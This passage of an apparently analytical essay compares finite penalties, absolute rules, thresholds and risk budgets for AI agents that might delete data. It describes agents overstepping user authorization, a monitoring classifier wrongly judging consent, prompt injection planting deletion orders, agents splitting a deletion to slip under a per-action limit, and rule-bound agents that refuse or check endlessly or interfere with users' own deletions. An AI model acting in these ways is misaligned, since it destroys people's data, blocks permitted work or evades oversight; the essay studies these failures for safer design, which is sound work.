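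Storage engineers have used such prices for decades. *Designing for disasters* (Keeton, Santos and colleagues, 2004) presents a tool that chooses between tape backup and several kinds of mirroring, which keeps an up-to-date second copy at another site. A manager enters a penalty per hour of lost updates and another per hour of downtime. The tool minimises the cost of the equipment plus the penalties, assuming one disaster a year.

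At $500 per hour of lost updates, a rate meant for students' files, it chose a tape backup every 12 hours, which could lose up to 36 hours of work. At $500,000, for company documents, it chose a mirror that could lag about two minutes behind. At $50 million, for a bank, it chose a mirror that never lags, so a finite penalty was enough to eliminate the loss. Because the penalty applies per hour, losing a week of work costs more than losing a minute, a difference the Safety First utility could not represent.

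Keeton and colleagues suggest that managers set these rates through business impact analysis, a standard way of estimating what an interruption would cost a company. They still call the rates "merely estimates", and those managers knew what the system stored, whereas an agent that finds an old directory on a build server usually doesn't know what is stored there.

The value of files is also likely to be heavily skewed. Andrew Leung, a computer scientist at the University of California, studied a large file system for three months. McGovern's *Low value content is destroying your website* reports that more than 90% of the files were never opened in that time, while about a dozen were opened 100,000 times or more. Visual Studio Magazine's *Most Network Data Sits Untouched* (2008) adds that files near a user's home directory tended to be used more than files deep in subfolders, which gives an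 agent a weak hint about a file's value. Use is only a rough guide, though, since people may not open important files such as tax records for years.

This skew makes averages hard to learn from experience. If one directory in 1,000 holds work worth 50,000 and the rest are worthless, the average value is 50. An agent that inspects 100 of them has a 90% chance of finding nothing valuable, and might then conclude that such directories are safe to delete.

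Owners also find it hard to judge their own files. In *Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage*, Khan, Tran and colleagues had 108 long-term users of Google Drive or Dropbox label 3,525 of their files. A program trained on such labels predicted with 79% accuracy whether the owner wanted to keep, delete or protect a file. Eight months later, 16 participants reviewed 136 files they had wanted to delete and changed their minds about roughly 14% of them, most often because they now thought the file might be useful. The zero risk assigned to option C is therefore slightly too low, since a person can approve a deletion and later regret it.

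### Errors in a small probability

At a weight of 50,000, underestimating option A's risk by half is enough to make the agent choose wrongly. If it estimates 0.05% instead of 0.1%, A scores 175 and B 169.5, so the agent deletes the directory at once. It would be slow to learn from experience that its estimate is wrong, because at a true risk of 0.1% there is a 37% chance that 1,000 such deletions in a row destroy nothing.

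The problem gets worse when the agent compares many plans. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is correct on average. To see why, let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate $\hat S_i$, and $j$ the one whose true value $S_j$ is highest. Then

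$$\hat S_i - S_i \ \ge\ \hat S_j - S_j,$$

because the estimate for $i$ is at least as high as the one for $j$ and its true value is no higher. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten.

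Suppose an agent thinks of 30 variants of option A, each worth 200 with a true risk of 0.1%, and its independent estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. Each variant has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to fall below the break-even probability of 0.061%. There is a 54% chance that at least one of the 30 does, in which case the agent deletes the directory at once, even though every variant is a poor choice. Considering more plans therefore makes the agent more dangerous. The effect is weaker if the errors are correlated, as they probably are when one language model proposes all the plans, but then a shared error affects whichever plan the agent chooses.

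A similar bias appears even when plans don't compete, if the agent accepts a plan only when it looks good enough. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this bias for systems that test proposed changes to themselves. If each change does harm of size $e$ and the test noise has a standard deviation of $e$, the changes that pass look better than they are by about $1.53e$ on average.

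The bias can also be arbitrarily large even when the model behind the estimates is accurate overall. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) attributes this to large errors that remain where data is sparse, which the search for the best option then selects. For an agent, data would be sparse for unusual commands in unfamiliar directories.

The outcome rule is vulnerable to the same errors, because the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk, which favours plans whose risk it has underestimated. But how attractive the task is doesn't affect the choice.

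### Tasks valuable enough to buy a loss

Accepting a certain loss for enough task value may be a fair trade if the figures are right. But the agent also has to estimate task value, often from the wording of a request, and people exaggerate how much their requests matter.

If a message describes the release as critical and the agent multiplies all its task values by 100, deleting at once is then worth 3,000 more than copying first, and the break-even probability rises from 0.061% to about 6%. Someone who wanted to cause damage could plant such a message.

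### Whether a language model uses the number

A language model may not act on a penalty that is only stated in its instructions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer earned nothing. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models declined about as rarely at a penalty of 100 as at 0.1.

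The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence. This improved every model's average score in the high-penalty tests on the hardest set of questions. For example, GPT-5-mini's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports more flexible behaviour. Qwen 80B took account of a confidence threshold in its instructions, although it gave its own confidence about 1.5 times as much weight. Qwen received the threshold directly, while the models that Wang and colleagues tested had to work it out from a penalty. It may therefore be better to calculate the break-even probability in the harness than to write a penalty of 50,000 in a prompt. Both experiments used questions with known answers, and newer models may respond differently, particularly when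 they are about to delete something.

### Caution about the estimates

Defenders of finite penalties can reply that standard remedies reduce all of these errors. Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with prior knowledge. Suppose past deletions of this kind destroyed something valuable in 0.1% of cases, and the agent's own estimate is 0.05%. If the agent weights the two equally, it gets 0.075%, which is above the break-even probability, so it copies the data before deleting it.

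With a correct prior, the expected disappointment is zero. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from, a fair objection when nobody has seen the directory before. But a company that runs thousands of agents could estimate one by counting how often their deletions go wrong.

A designer can also build a margin for errors in risk estimates into the weight. At a weight of 500,000, the agent would have to underestimate option A's risk 14-fold before it deleted the directory at once, and overestimate option B's risk 18-fold before it stopped to ask. Exaggerated requests require a cap on task value instead. If no task can count for more than 1,000, an agent with a weight of 50,000 never accepts more than two percentage points of extra risk, however urgent the message.

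People also accept such trades every day when they empty the trash without checking each file or put off backups because they are busy. Keeton and colleagues write that no storage design can guarantee safety, and their tool selected a design that could lose 36 hours of students' work because better protection would have cost more than the penalties it avoided. It would be odd to forbid an agent from taking a risk that the data's owner takes routinely. This argument is strong when the data belongs to the person who assigned the task, but much weaker on a shared server, where the user who wants the build finished sooner may not be the one who loses a year's work.

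## Does an absolute rule stop the agent from acting?

People who empty the trash without checking every file accept a small risk to save time. An agent that follows an outcome rule can never do this, and critics of absolute rules argue that such an agent would get almost nothing done. The argument has four steps:

1. Almost every option carries some chance of destroying data. Writing a log can fill a disk, a restart can interrupt a half-finished write, and a disk can fail while the agent waits for an answer.
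2. Two different options almost never carry exactly the same chance.
3. Under an outcome rule, task value counts only between options that carry exactly the same chance.
4. Task value therefore almost never counts, and the agent takes the option with the lowest risk, however little it achieves.

Step 3 is the definition of the rule, so a defender of the rule has to reject step 1 or step 2. Step 1 is hard to reject because, as Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, nearly anything that could be true has some probability given a person's evidence. Step 2 fails if the agent rounds small risks to zero, but that already changes the rule.

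The philosopher Shelly Kagan described people in this position as having to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". Barrington (2022) quotes the line in *Deontological decision theory* and agrees that a strict ordering has this result. This result applies to ideal agents and doesn't show how often current models stop to ask.

For a software agent, though, the lowest-risk option isn't always to do nothing. On the build server, asking a person carried no risk. Suppose instead that the disk has a 0.0002% chance of failing and destroying the only copy before anyone answers. Copying and then deleting carries a 0.001% risk, so the agent asks. If the chance of disk failure were 0.002%, the agent would copy and delete. It compares only the risks of data loss, so in the first case it would ask even if the delay ruined the company.

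No agent can estimate risks this small. To be 95% confident that waiting carries a risk below 0.001%, it would have to observe about 300,000 similar waits without a loss. The risk also grows with the length of the wait. If the risk is 0.0002% per hour, the agent asks when it expects an answer within five hours and otherwise deletes. Under a finite penalty of 50,000, raising the risk from 0.0002% to 0.002% adds 0.9 points to the expected penalty, and the agent copies first in both cases.

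Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their Safety First agent with a small diagram in which it does pursue reward. From one starting state, the agent gives up a large reward for a safer route, but from another the two routes are equally safe, so it takes the more rewarding one. The routes are equally safe because every dangerous step in the diagram has the same 0.1 probability of disaster, whereas two shell commands would hardly ever be exactly as risky as each other.

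### Checking without end

An outcome rule also gives the agent a reason to keep checking. Suppose the agent has nobody to ask, and each comparison of the copy with the original catches 90% of the faults that earlier comparisons missed. Leaving aside any risk from the delay, copying and deleting carries a risk of 0.001% with no check, 0.0001% after one and 0.00001% after two. Every further check lowers the risk, so the agent must make it before deleting anything. Since it can always make another check, it never deletes the original, and the disk stays full. If the agent has a deadline, it keeps checking until then.

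With a finite penalty of 50,000 points, the first check is worth 0.45 points and the second is worth 0.045. If the delay from each check subtracts 0.1 points, the agent checks once and then deletes.

An infinite penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the agent reckless. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes a doctor with three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20% chance, a 1% chance and a minute chance of killing the patient. If a death counts as infinitely bad, the three medicines come out equally bad despite their different risks, just as good and poor tasks came out equal, so the doctor may give any of them. Lexicographic ordering ranks the medicines correctly, but it still causes paralysis.

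### The two skiers

Philosophers know this as a problem about absolute moral prohibitions, such as a ban on killing the innocent whatever the benefits. Someone who accepts such a ban may be unsure whether a particular act would break it. Huemer considers three policies for such cases:

- Zero tolerance: any chance of breaking the ban rules the act out. Since any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten making, an absolute duty to keep promises would rule out every act.
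- Maximal tolerance: only certainty rules the act out. Hardly anything is certain, so the ban never applies. An agent could delete a directory that is 99.9% likely to hold the only copy.
- A threshold: the ban applies when the chance exceeds some limit.

The threshold looks the most sensible, but Jackson and Smith (2006) made the best-known objection to it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier endangering it. The moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker in defence of others but never allows killing an innocent person, and the shooter can't tell whether either skier means any harm.

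Suppose the limit is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Under the theory, each shot is permissible on its own, but shooting both skiers is not, because that carries a 17% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

Huemer traces the problem to a principle that seems hard to reject. If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, because cutting each wire is then right only if one doesn't cut the other. It does apply to the two shots, because whether it is right to fire one doesn't depend on whether one fires the other.

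Several philosophers have defended thresholds. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* cites two 2008 replies to Jackson and Smith, one by Hawley and the other by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch base the prohibition on what each possible victim could object to. If the limit applies to each person separately, neither skier faces more than a 9% risk, and the shooter may shoot both.

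Huemer objects that limits of this kind can favour a massacre. Suppose again that the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by having a computer destroy one of ten cities at random. Each city holds a million innocent people, but each person faces only a 10% risk, so the soldier must let the computer destroy a city. Similarly, on a server with 10,000 customers, a limit of 0.01% per customer would let an agent delete a randomly chosen customer's database, yet forbid a useful command with a 0.011% chance of damaging one particular database. The objection is decisive against a per-owner limit used alone, but a designer could add a second limit on the total risk across owners.

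Tarsney defends a threshold by deriving it instead of choosing it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney treats keeping an absolute duty as better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking it as worse than any ordinary loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the directory on the build server holds the only copy. Asking a person has probability $p$ of a result worth at least 200, because it keeps the duty if there is one. Deleting at once has probability $1-p$ of such a result. Asking therefore dominates exactly when $p$ is at least 50%.

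This answers the complaint that any limit is arbitrary, but a 50% limit is useless for protecting data. Tarsney concedes that it also seems too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles. According to a footnote, the threshold can come arbitrarily close to zero if the agent is also uncertain about the value of the options, and it then rises with how much the agent gives up by choosing the safe option and falls with the severity of the violation. This threshold behaves much like the break-even probability under a finite penalty.

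### Four ways to loosen the rule

A designer who wants to keep an absolute rule can loosen it, for example by permitting risks below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.01%, the agent on the build server copies and deletes whether waiting carries a 0.0002% or a 0.002% risk, because the rule permits all those risks and copying is worth more. Small errors in the risk estimates then matter only near the threshold.

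The designer has to decide what the probability limit applies to. Some philosophers would apply it to each outcome separately, but Martin Smith shows that what the agent may ignore then depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Suppose the agent may ignore outcomes less likely than 1 in 5 million, and a friend takes a random pill from a pile of 10 million, of which ten contain poison and the rest cure headaches. The chance that the friend takes a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which the agent must take seriously. But the chance that the friend takes any particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 10 million, so if the agent lists the ten separately, it may ignore them all. If it also lists every harmless pill separately, it may ignore every possible outcome.

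In *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), Chad Lee-Stronach defends absolute priorities but ignores outcomes that are too unlikely compared with the most likely one, so at least one outcome always remains. Martin Smith replies that describing the outcomes in more detail can still change the verdict. For data, a simpler fix is to add up the chances of every loss an action could cause before comparing the total with the limit.

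Adding up in this way treats a lost photograph like a lost database. Barrington proposes Filtered Maximization, which limits the expected severity instead. In the worked example, a killing counts as −10 million and people must reject any act whose expected total is below −1,000. They may therefore take a 0.01% risk of killing one person, but only a 0.001% risk of killing ten. For data, the limit might be an expected loss of 5 points, which allows a 0.01% risk of losing work worth 50,000 points and a 0.0001% risk of losing a database worth 5 million. This is more sensible than a single limit on probability, but the designer now has to assign a value to the data, which an absolute rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

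Barrington also points out that if all permitted risks count the same, someone whose car already carries a small enough risk to ignore has no reason to prefer a self-driving car that is much safer and no worse in any other way. The designer can correct this by applying a finite penalty to risks within the limit.

Martin Smith would replace the probability threshold with one based on abnormality, so that an agent may ignore an outcome only if it would need enough explanation. If an agent deletes a folder that a build tool regenerates every night and this destroys somebody's thesis, there must be some explanation for how the thesis got there. If it deletes one of 10,000 folders at random, knowing that one of them holds a thesis, a loss needs no special explanation, so the agent must not ignore that risk however many folders there are. But a likely outcome can also count as abnormal, and Smith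 admits it is troubling that his rule would let an agent ignore it.

**Slack** is a margin above the lowest available risk. The agent considers only the options within this margin and takes the most valuable one. With a margin of 0.01 percentage points, the agent on the build server copies first. Slack also avoids the circular preferences that arise when an agent ignores small differences between pairs of options, because the agent compares every option with the safest one. Shakerinava and colleagues credit Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) with a planning algorithm for ordered objectives that provably converges when each objective has some slack.

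However, the margin can make the agent less careful when it loses an option it wasn't going to use. Suppose the margin is 0.0995 percentage points. When the agent can ask a person at no risk, it must reject deleting at once, which carries a 0.1% risk, and it copies first. If nobody is available, copying first becomes the safest option, at 0.001%. Deleting at once is then within the margin, so the agent does that instead. The agent will also use the whole margin for a gain of one point, although designers might want the margin so that it can accept a little more risk for a large gain.

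An action rule avoids the paralysis argument for a different reason. Huemer notes that zero tolerance is workable if people can be certain whether an act breaks the rule. Some philosophers hope the doctrine of double effect can provide this certainty. It forbids intended harm but sometimes allows harm that a person merely foresees, and people might know their own intentions for certain. Huemer replies that someone who intentionally harms a person may still be unsure whether that person is innocent, and therefore whether the act breaks the rule.

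An agent is in a better position, because it can read its own command and see whether `rm` is in it. It can then obey the rule perfectly and still do any task that doesn't need `rm`. It loses this certainty when it runs a program it hasn't read. For instance, `make clean` runs the clean-up commands that a project's programmers wrote, and these often include `rm`. If the rule covers what the program does, the agent must again choose between zero tolerance, maximal tolerance and a threshold, unless the harness can check the program's file operations as they happen. If the rule covers only the text of the command, the agent can still be certain that it is obeying, but the rule may not protect the data.

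The last remedy is to always permit the agent to do nothing, however risky that is. This guarantees at least one permitted option, which is useful under a threshold rule but does little good under an outcome rule. If the designer counts the risk of doing nothing as zero, the agent will do nothing whenever every other option carries a risk. Measuring each option's risk relative to that of doing nothing doesn't help either, because subtracting the same number from every option leaves their order unchanged.

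The designer could go further and treat all options no riskier than waiting as tied. If waiting has a 0.002% risk of data loss, the agent can then choose among those options by task value. But if waiting has a 0.0002% risk, copying is riskier than waiting and the agent waits, so the choice still depends on digits that nobody can estimate.

### Ten thousand small risks

Of these remedies, the threshold does most to get the agent working again, but it limits each action separately. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with a 0.001% risk each stays at a tenth of a 0.01% limit every time. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

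$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

That is only 20 sessions of 500 commands. At the limit itself, the chance would be 63%.

The agent can also get round the limit by dividing up its work. Deleting the old directory in one command carries a 0.1% risk, which is over the limit. Suppose the directory has 1,000 subfolders, and the only copy, if there is one, is equally likely to be in any of them. Deleting one subfolder then carries a 0.0001% risk, which is within the limit. The rule therefore allows the agent to delete all the subfolders one by one, although the total risk is the same as for the forbidden command. An agent searching for the most valuable permitted plan would do this even if it didn't intend to evade the rule.

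Tarsney accepts something close to this result for moral prohibitions. On this view, a series of choices is acceptable if each choice is acceptable when judged separately. The shooter may shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, because this carries out two separate decisions. But if the only way to stop either skier is a single shot that kills both, the shooter faces one decision with a 17% risk and must not fire. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive. For a software agent it would also be impractical, because the agent can script the same work as one command or 1,000.

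The alternative is worse for a strict absolutist, as Tarsney shows with a chain of small steps. Suppose a person may run a 1% risk of killing someone innocent in order to save ten people. Then 1,000 people may each do so to save a different group of ten. If they may, one person may do it 1,000 times over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing one button that carries out all 1,000 decisions. It is hard to see why it should matter if the button is the only option, if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, or if the person knows their names. But now the person may knowingly kill ten people to save 10,000, which the absolute ban was meant to rule out. Tarsney thinks the least bad step to reject is the one from many decisions to a single decision.

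A cumulative risk budget stops the chain much earlier, by limiting the total. If the agent's actions over a month have loss probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the budget is $\rho$, the rule is

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n \le \rho.$$

The chance of at least one loss is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below $\rho$ even if the risks are correlated. Dividing a deletion into 1,000 parts no longer helps the agent stay within the budget, because together the parts use as much of it as the whole deletion.

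With a risk budget of 0.1% a month, the agent can copy and delete 100 times at a risk of 0.001% each. It must refuse the 101st time, even if the directory, the risk and the benefit are the same as before. It must then also refuse to make a backup that has any chance of overwriting something. Strictly, it can't even wait for a person, because the disk may fail in the meantime, so the designer has to exempt at least one option from the budget. It helps to always allow the agent to do nothing. An exhausted budget slows the work down if a person is available, but may stop it on a server that runs unattended overnight.

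Huemer raises the same difficulty about juries. If a jury's cumulative risk of convicting an innocent person is limited to 5%, a jury with no earlier convictions could convict at a 95% probability of guilt, but one that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99%. This seems unfair to the second jury's current defendant, whose case is no different. The problem is less troubling for data, because nobody has a right to have a directory deleted, and a company may reasonably want fewer risky jobs after a month with many of them.

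It is harder to decide whether each agent should have its own budget or all agents should share one. If 100 agents each have a monthly budget of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them destroys data that month can be up to about 9.5%. A shared budget prevents this, but one agent's clean-up can use it up and block another agent's urgent repair later that day. A budget that renews every month also doesn't limit the lifetime risk. At 0.1% a month, the chance of a loss over ten years can reach 11%.

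The agent also needs a way to decide which jobs to use its budget on. A month's allowance covers deleting at once in one job, for a gain of 120 points over asking, or copying and deleting in 100 jobs, for a gain of 9,000. Suppose 200 jobs arrive in a month, and copying and deleting gains 90 points over asking in half of them and 30 in the other half. An agent that takes jobs in order of arrival may use much of its budget on the less valuable half, while one that plans well saves it all for the jobs that gain 90. A finite penalty with any weight between 3 million and 9 million would lead to the same choices as good planning, without the agent having to keep a running total of risk, but it would not cap the risk in a month when 1,000 valuable jobs arrived.

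## What happens when deletion is the task, or when every option loses data?

The losses considered so far were accidents that might happen while the agent did something else. But often the task itself is to delete data. A tester wants last week's fake customers removed from a database, or a server has to delete its oldest logs every night (log rotation). In these cases the chance of losing the data is close to 100%, and the loss is intended.

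When the task is to delete data, an outcome rule taken literally makes the agent refuse, because refusing destroys nothing. An action rule does the same if its list of forbidden commands includes one the task requires. A finite penalty works only if its weight reflects how much the data matters. For a task worth 200, the agent would delete fake customer records if their database had a weight near zero, but not if every database had a weight of 50,000.

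### Who agreed to what

An absolute rule therefore needs an exception for consent, so that destroying data doesn't count as a loss if someone entitled to decide has agreed to it. The agent then has to judge whether the agreement covers what it is about to delete.

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete "the test database", and the server has two databases with "test" in their names. The agent is 99% sure which one the user means, and the other holds work worth 50,000. The task is worth 200, and each question to the user subtracts 20. Under a finite penalty of 50,000, deleting at once has an expected score of −300. If one question reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.01%, asking first raises the expected score to 175. Asking twice can't score more than 160, so the agent asks once. Under an outcome rule, it keeps asking, just as it would keep checking a copy.

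Designers of an action rule can avoid this by tying the exception to the user's wording. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model (a classifier) approves or blocks commands in the user's place. The built-in unconditional block is against leaking data. Anthropic lets users lift other blocks, such as the one on force-pushes, by describing the exact action. A user has to say something like "force-push this branch", because "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push.

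But a user can request a command without knowing what it will destroy. Someone who asks for a force-push may not know that it would erase commits a colleague added an hour ago, and those commits weren't the user's to give up.

Consent can also be too broad. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) criticises how agents get permission under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting them to tools, in which users approve a tool and not a particular call. A user who approves a deletion tool for one temporary file may also have approved it for the whole drive. According to Anthropic, users can even turn off the prompt for dangerous `rm` commands in Claude Code's most permissive mode, although rules that forbid a command outright still apply.

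A deletion request may not come from the user. An attacker can hide "delete the old backups" in a web page or file that the agent reads. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a proposal for erasing a language model's memories of its users, raises this problem for deletion tools and suggests that the system may have to confirm every deletion with the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives text from tools and quoted documents no authority by default.

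An agent can also delete the wrong thing when a user has asked for a deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Permission to delete one virtual machine likewise doesn't cover another that the agent picks instead.

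Judging consent seems to be harder than recognising danger. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the force-push or deletion was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The sample is small, but it suggests that a rule with a consent exception is only about as reliable as the agent's judgement of consent.

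Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured this more broadly, using 286 tasks in which the agent could do something the user hadn't authorised, such as deleting files or posting from the user's account, but never had to. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

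Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may have helped, but agents may also have asked more often in tasks where they were already less likely to overstep.

Zhang and colleagues count an unauthorised action as a failure even if it does no harm. In their opening example, an agent was asked only to suggest which emails to delete, but it deleted some worthless promotions. A finite penalty on lost data would be tiny here. An absolute rule with a consent exception would still count the deletion as a violation because the user hadn't agreed to it, so the exception makes the rule about permission rather than data.

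The exception can also remove too much protection. Log rotation relies on standing consent, such as a policy that allows deleting logs older than 90 days. If the company is investigating a break-in that began 89 days ago, investigators need the logs that are about to be deleted. The policy still permits the deletion, so the absolute rule doesn't protect them. Under a finite penalty, the agent could notice that the logs have become valuable and ask before deleting them.

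### A legal duty to erase

Sometimes the law requires a company to destroy data that it would rather keep. *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides that "the controller shall have the obligation to erase personal data without undue delay" on certain grounds. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. According to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, these grounds include cases where the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose, the organisation processed it unlawfully, or the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other lawful basis for keeping it.

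An outcome rule without an exception would make the agent break this law every time. The usual precaution of copying a customer's records before deleting them, as in option B on the build server, doesn't work either, because the copy still contains the personal data. The company hasn't erased the data until that copy is gone too, so the agent succeeds only when nobody can restore it.

With finite penalties, a designer can penalize the agent for keeping records it has a duty to delete. But the agent will then ignore the duty whenever the data is worth more than the penalty. If a customer's purchase history is worth 300 to the company and the expected penalty for ignoring a deletion request is 200, the agent keeps the history. A company that wants to obey the law needs to make the duty a constraint, even if its agent weighs every other loss.

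An absolutist now has two absolute rules, one against destroying data and one that sometimes requires it. Putting the duty to delete first is risky because it has exceptions, such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim. An agent that erases a customer's file during a lawsuit may destroy evidence that the company was entitled to keep. The law rules out only *undue* delay, so the company can have a person check the request and name the records. The agent then has specific consent to delete them.

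*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) proposes that an AI system should use the context to work out which aims are constraints and which it may trade off, before it compares any options. It treats asking, refusing and passing a case to a person as actions to choose among, like option C. This fits erasure well, because an agent may have to keep a customer file on Monday and destroy it on Tuesday. However, the agent still has to recognise which requirement applies, and Anthropic's classifier tended to fail at that step.

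### Saving over a file

Every time an agent saves a change to a file, it overwrites the previous version. If each overwritten version counts as a loss, an outcome rule lets the agent only create new files. It could save each change under a new name, but the old versions would eventually fill the disk and the agent couldn't delete them. An action rule that forbids overwriting would stop nearly all programming work, and one that permits it would not cover the largest group of incidents in Zhong and colleagues' collection.

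A finite penalty works well for most edits, since someone who asks for a correction usually places no value on the mistake. It works less well when an agent replaces a long function with a shorter one and drops a special case that somebody needed. The agent presumably thought the old code was worthless, so it would have set the penalty at zero.

Both absolute rules therefore need a way to distinguish loss from change, and the most practical test is probably whether the old contents still exist elsewhere. Claude Code's auto mode comes close to this test. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier because, according to Anthropic, people can review those edits through version control. But a file inside the project may contain uncommitted edits, which version control can't restore.

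Before each write, the harness could compare the file with its last committed version. If they match, Git already has any text the edit would destroy. If they differ, or Git isn't tracking the file, the harness saves a copy first. Nobody has to judge what the old text was worth, but the harness will save many copies that nobody needs.

### When every option loses data

Suppose a laboratory's disk is failing and an agent has time and room to rescue only one of two datasets. The interview recordings are worth 1,000 and the trial results 100,000. If left on the disk, the recordings have a 10% chance of surviving and the results a 20% chance.

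| What the agent rescues | Probability of losing something | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 80% | 80,000 |
| Trial results | 90% | 900 |
| Neither | 98% | 80,900 |

Under the outcome rule, the agent picks the option with the smallest probability of losing any data, so it rescues the recordings and probably loses the trial results. Under a finite penalty, it compares how much data each option would lose and rescues the results. If the disk were certain to fail, every option would lose something, and the agent following the outcome rule would choose by task value, perhaps rescuing whichever dataset copies faster.

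A threshold rule with a limit of 0.01% forbids all three options, including doing nothing. An action rule permits all three, because copying isn't destructive. The agent then chooses by task value, so it saves the results if it was asked to rescue what it can, but it may carry on with a build if that is its job.

The action rule does worse when, for example, malware on one server is encrypting a company's shared files and the only fast way to stop it is to wipe that server, which holds unsaved results worth 5,000. There is a 30% chance that the shared files, worth 400,000, have no usable backup. Wiping the server loses 5,000 for certain, while waiting has an expected loss of 120,000. Under a finite penalty, the agent wipes the server. An action rule against wiping makes it wait. The outcome rule also makes it wait, because loss is certain if it wipes the server but only 30% likely if it waits.

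But a finite penalty can also make the agent act on weak evidence. With these figures, it wipes the server if the chance that the malware is real is above about 4%. An attacker who wanted to destroy the unsaved results would only need to fake a moderately convincing alarm.

Control engineers have studied what to do when a system can't meet all its constraints. Pavlasek, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints*, consider a planetary lander with limited power. Its designers rank the constraints, for example landing in the safe area first, then not contaminating a scientific site, then being close enough for a rover to reach it. The method has two stages:

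1. Find the longest run of constraints, counting from the top of the ranking, that the lander can still satisfy together.
2. Among the landings that satisfy those constraints, choose the best one for the mission.

A choice is "blameworthy" if the lander ends up outside the best set it could have reached. Pavlasek and colleagues prove that, for some mission objectives, no single continuous score gives the same choices as the two stages. Any score that always leads to the best reachable set must rate points inside a set at least as highly as points on its edge, but the best point for the mission may be on the edge.

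They also simulated one 12-second descent with five nested sets of acceptable landings. The third set was the best the lander could reach, and the two-stage method reached it. Under a single weighted score, the lander reached the fourth set with one choice of weights and landed with too much sideways speed for any of the five with another.

In the laboratory example, the method lets a designer rank the datasets without assigning a numerical penalty to each loss. If the trial results rank above the recordings, the agent gives up the recordings. The proof matters less here than for a lander, because an agent choosing from a short list can get the same ranking from large enough weights. Pavlasek and colleagues leave uncertain systems to future work and assume that the system can always satisfy at least the top constraint. If the agent can't guarantee that even the trial results will survive,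 the method needs another fallback.

Doing nothing is a poor fallback here. The *Model Spec* says OpenAI's models should default to inaction when two of its top-level principles conflict. This makes sense for a request to help with something dangerous, but on the failing disk, inaction probably loses both datasets. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how Claude models should behave, notes that refusing always satisfies the hard constraints, because they restrict only Claude's own actions. An action rule against deletion also always leaves the agent a permitted action, but the only one may be to do nothing while the data is lost.

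An agent can also create a forced choice by stopping halfway. Suppose it has copied half of a company's customer records into a new table when a rule blocks the next step, and both tables are now receiving orders. Continuing may destroy data, but so may stopping. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop in the middle. Under an action rule, an agent should therefore check its whole plan against the list before running the first command.

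### Losses that other people cause

An outcome rule that counts every loss, whoever causes it, would require an agent to stop a user from deleting an old project, perhaps by making the folder read-only. It would also require the agent to copy people's private files to places where their owners can't delete them, because every extra copy makes a loss less likely. Researchers studying impact measures have found similar behaviour, which they call interference.

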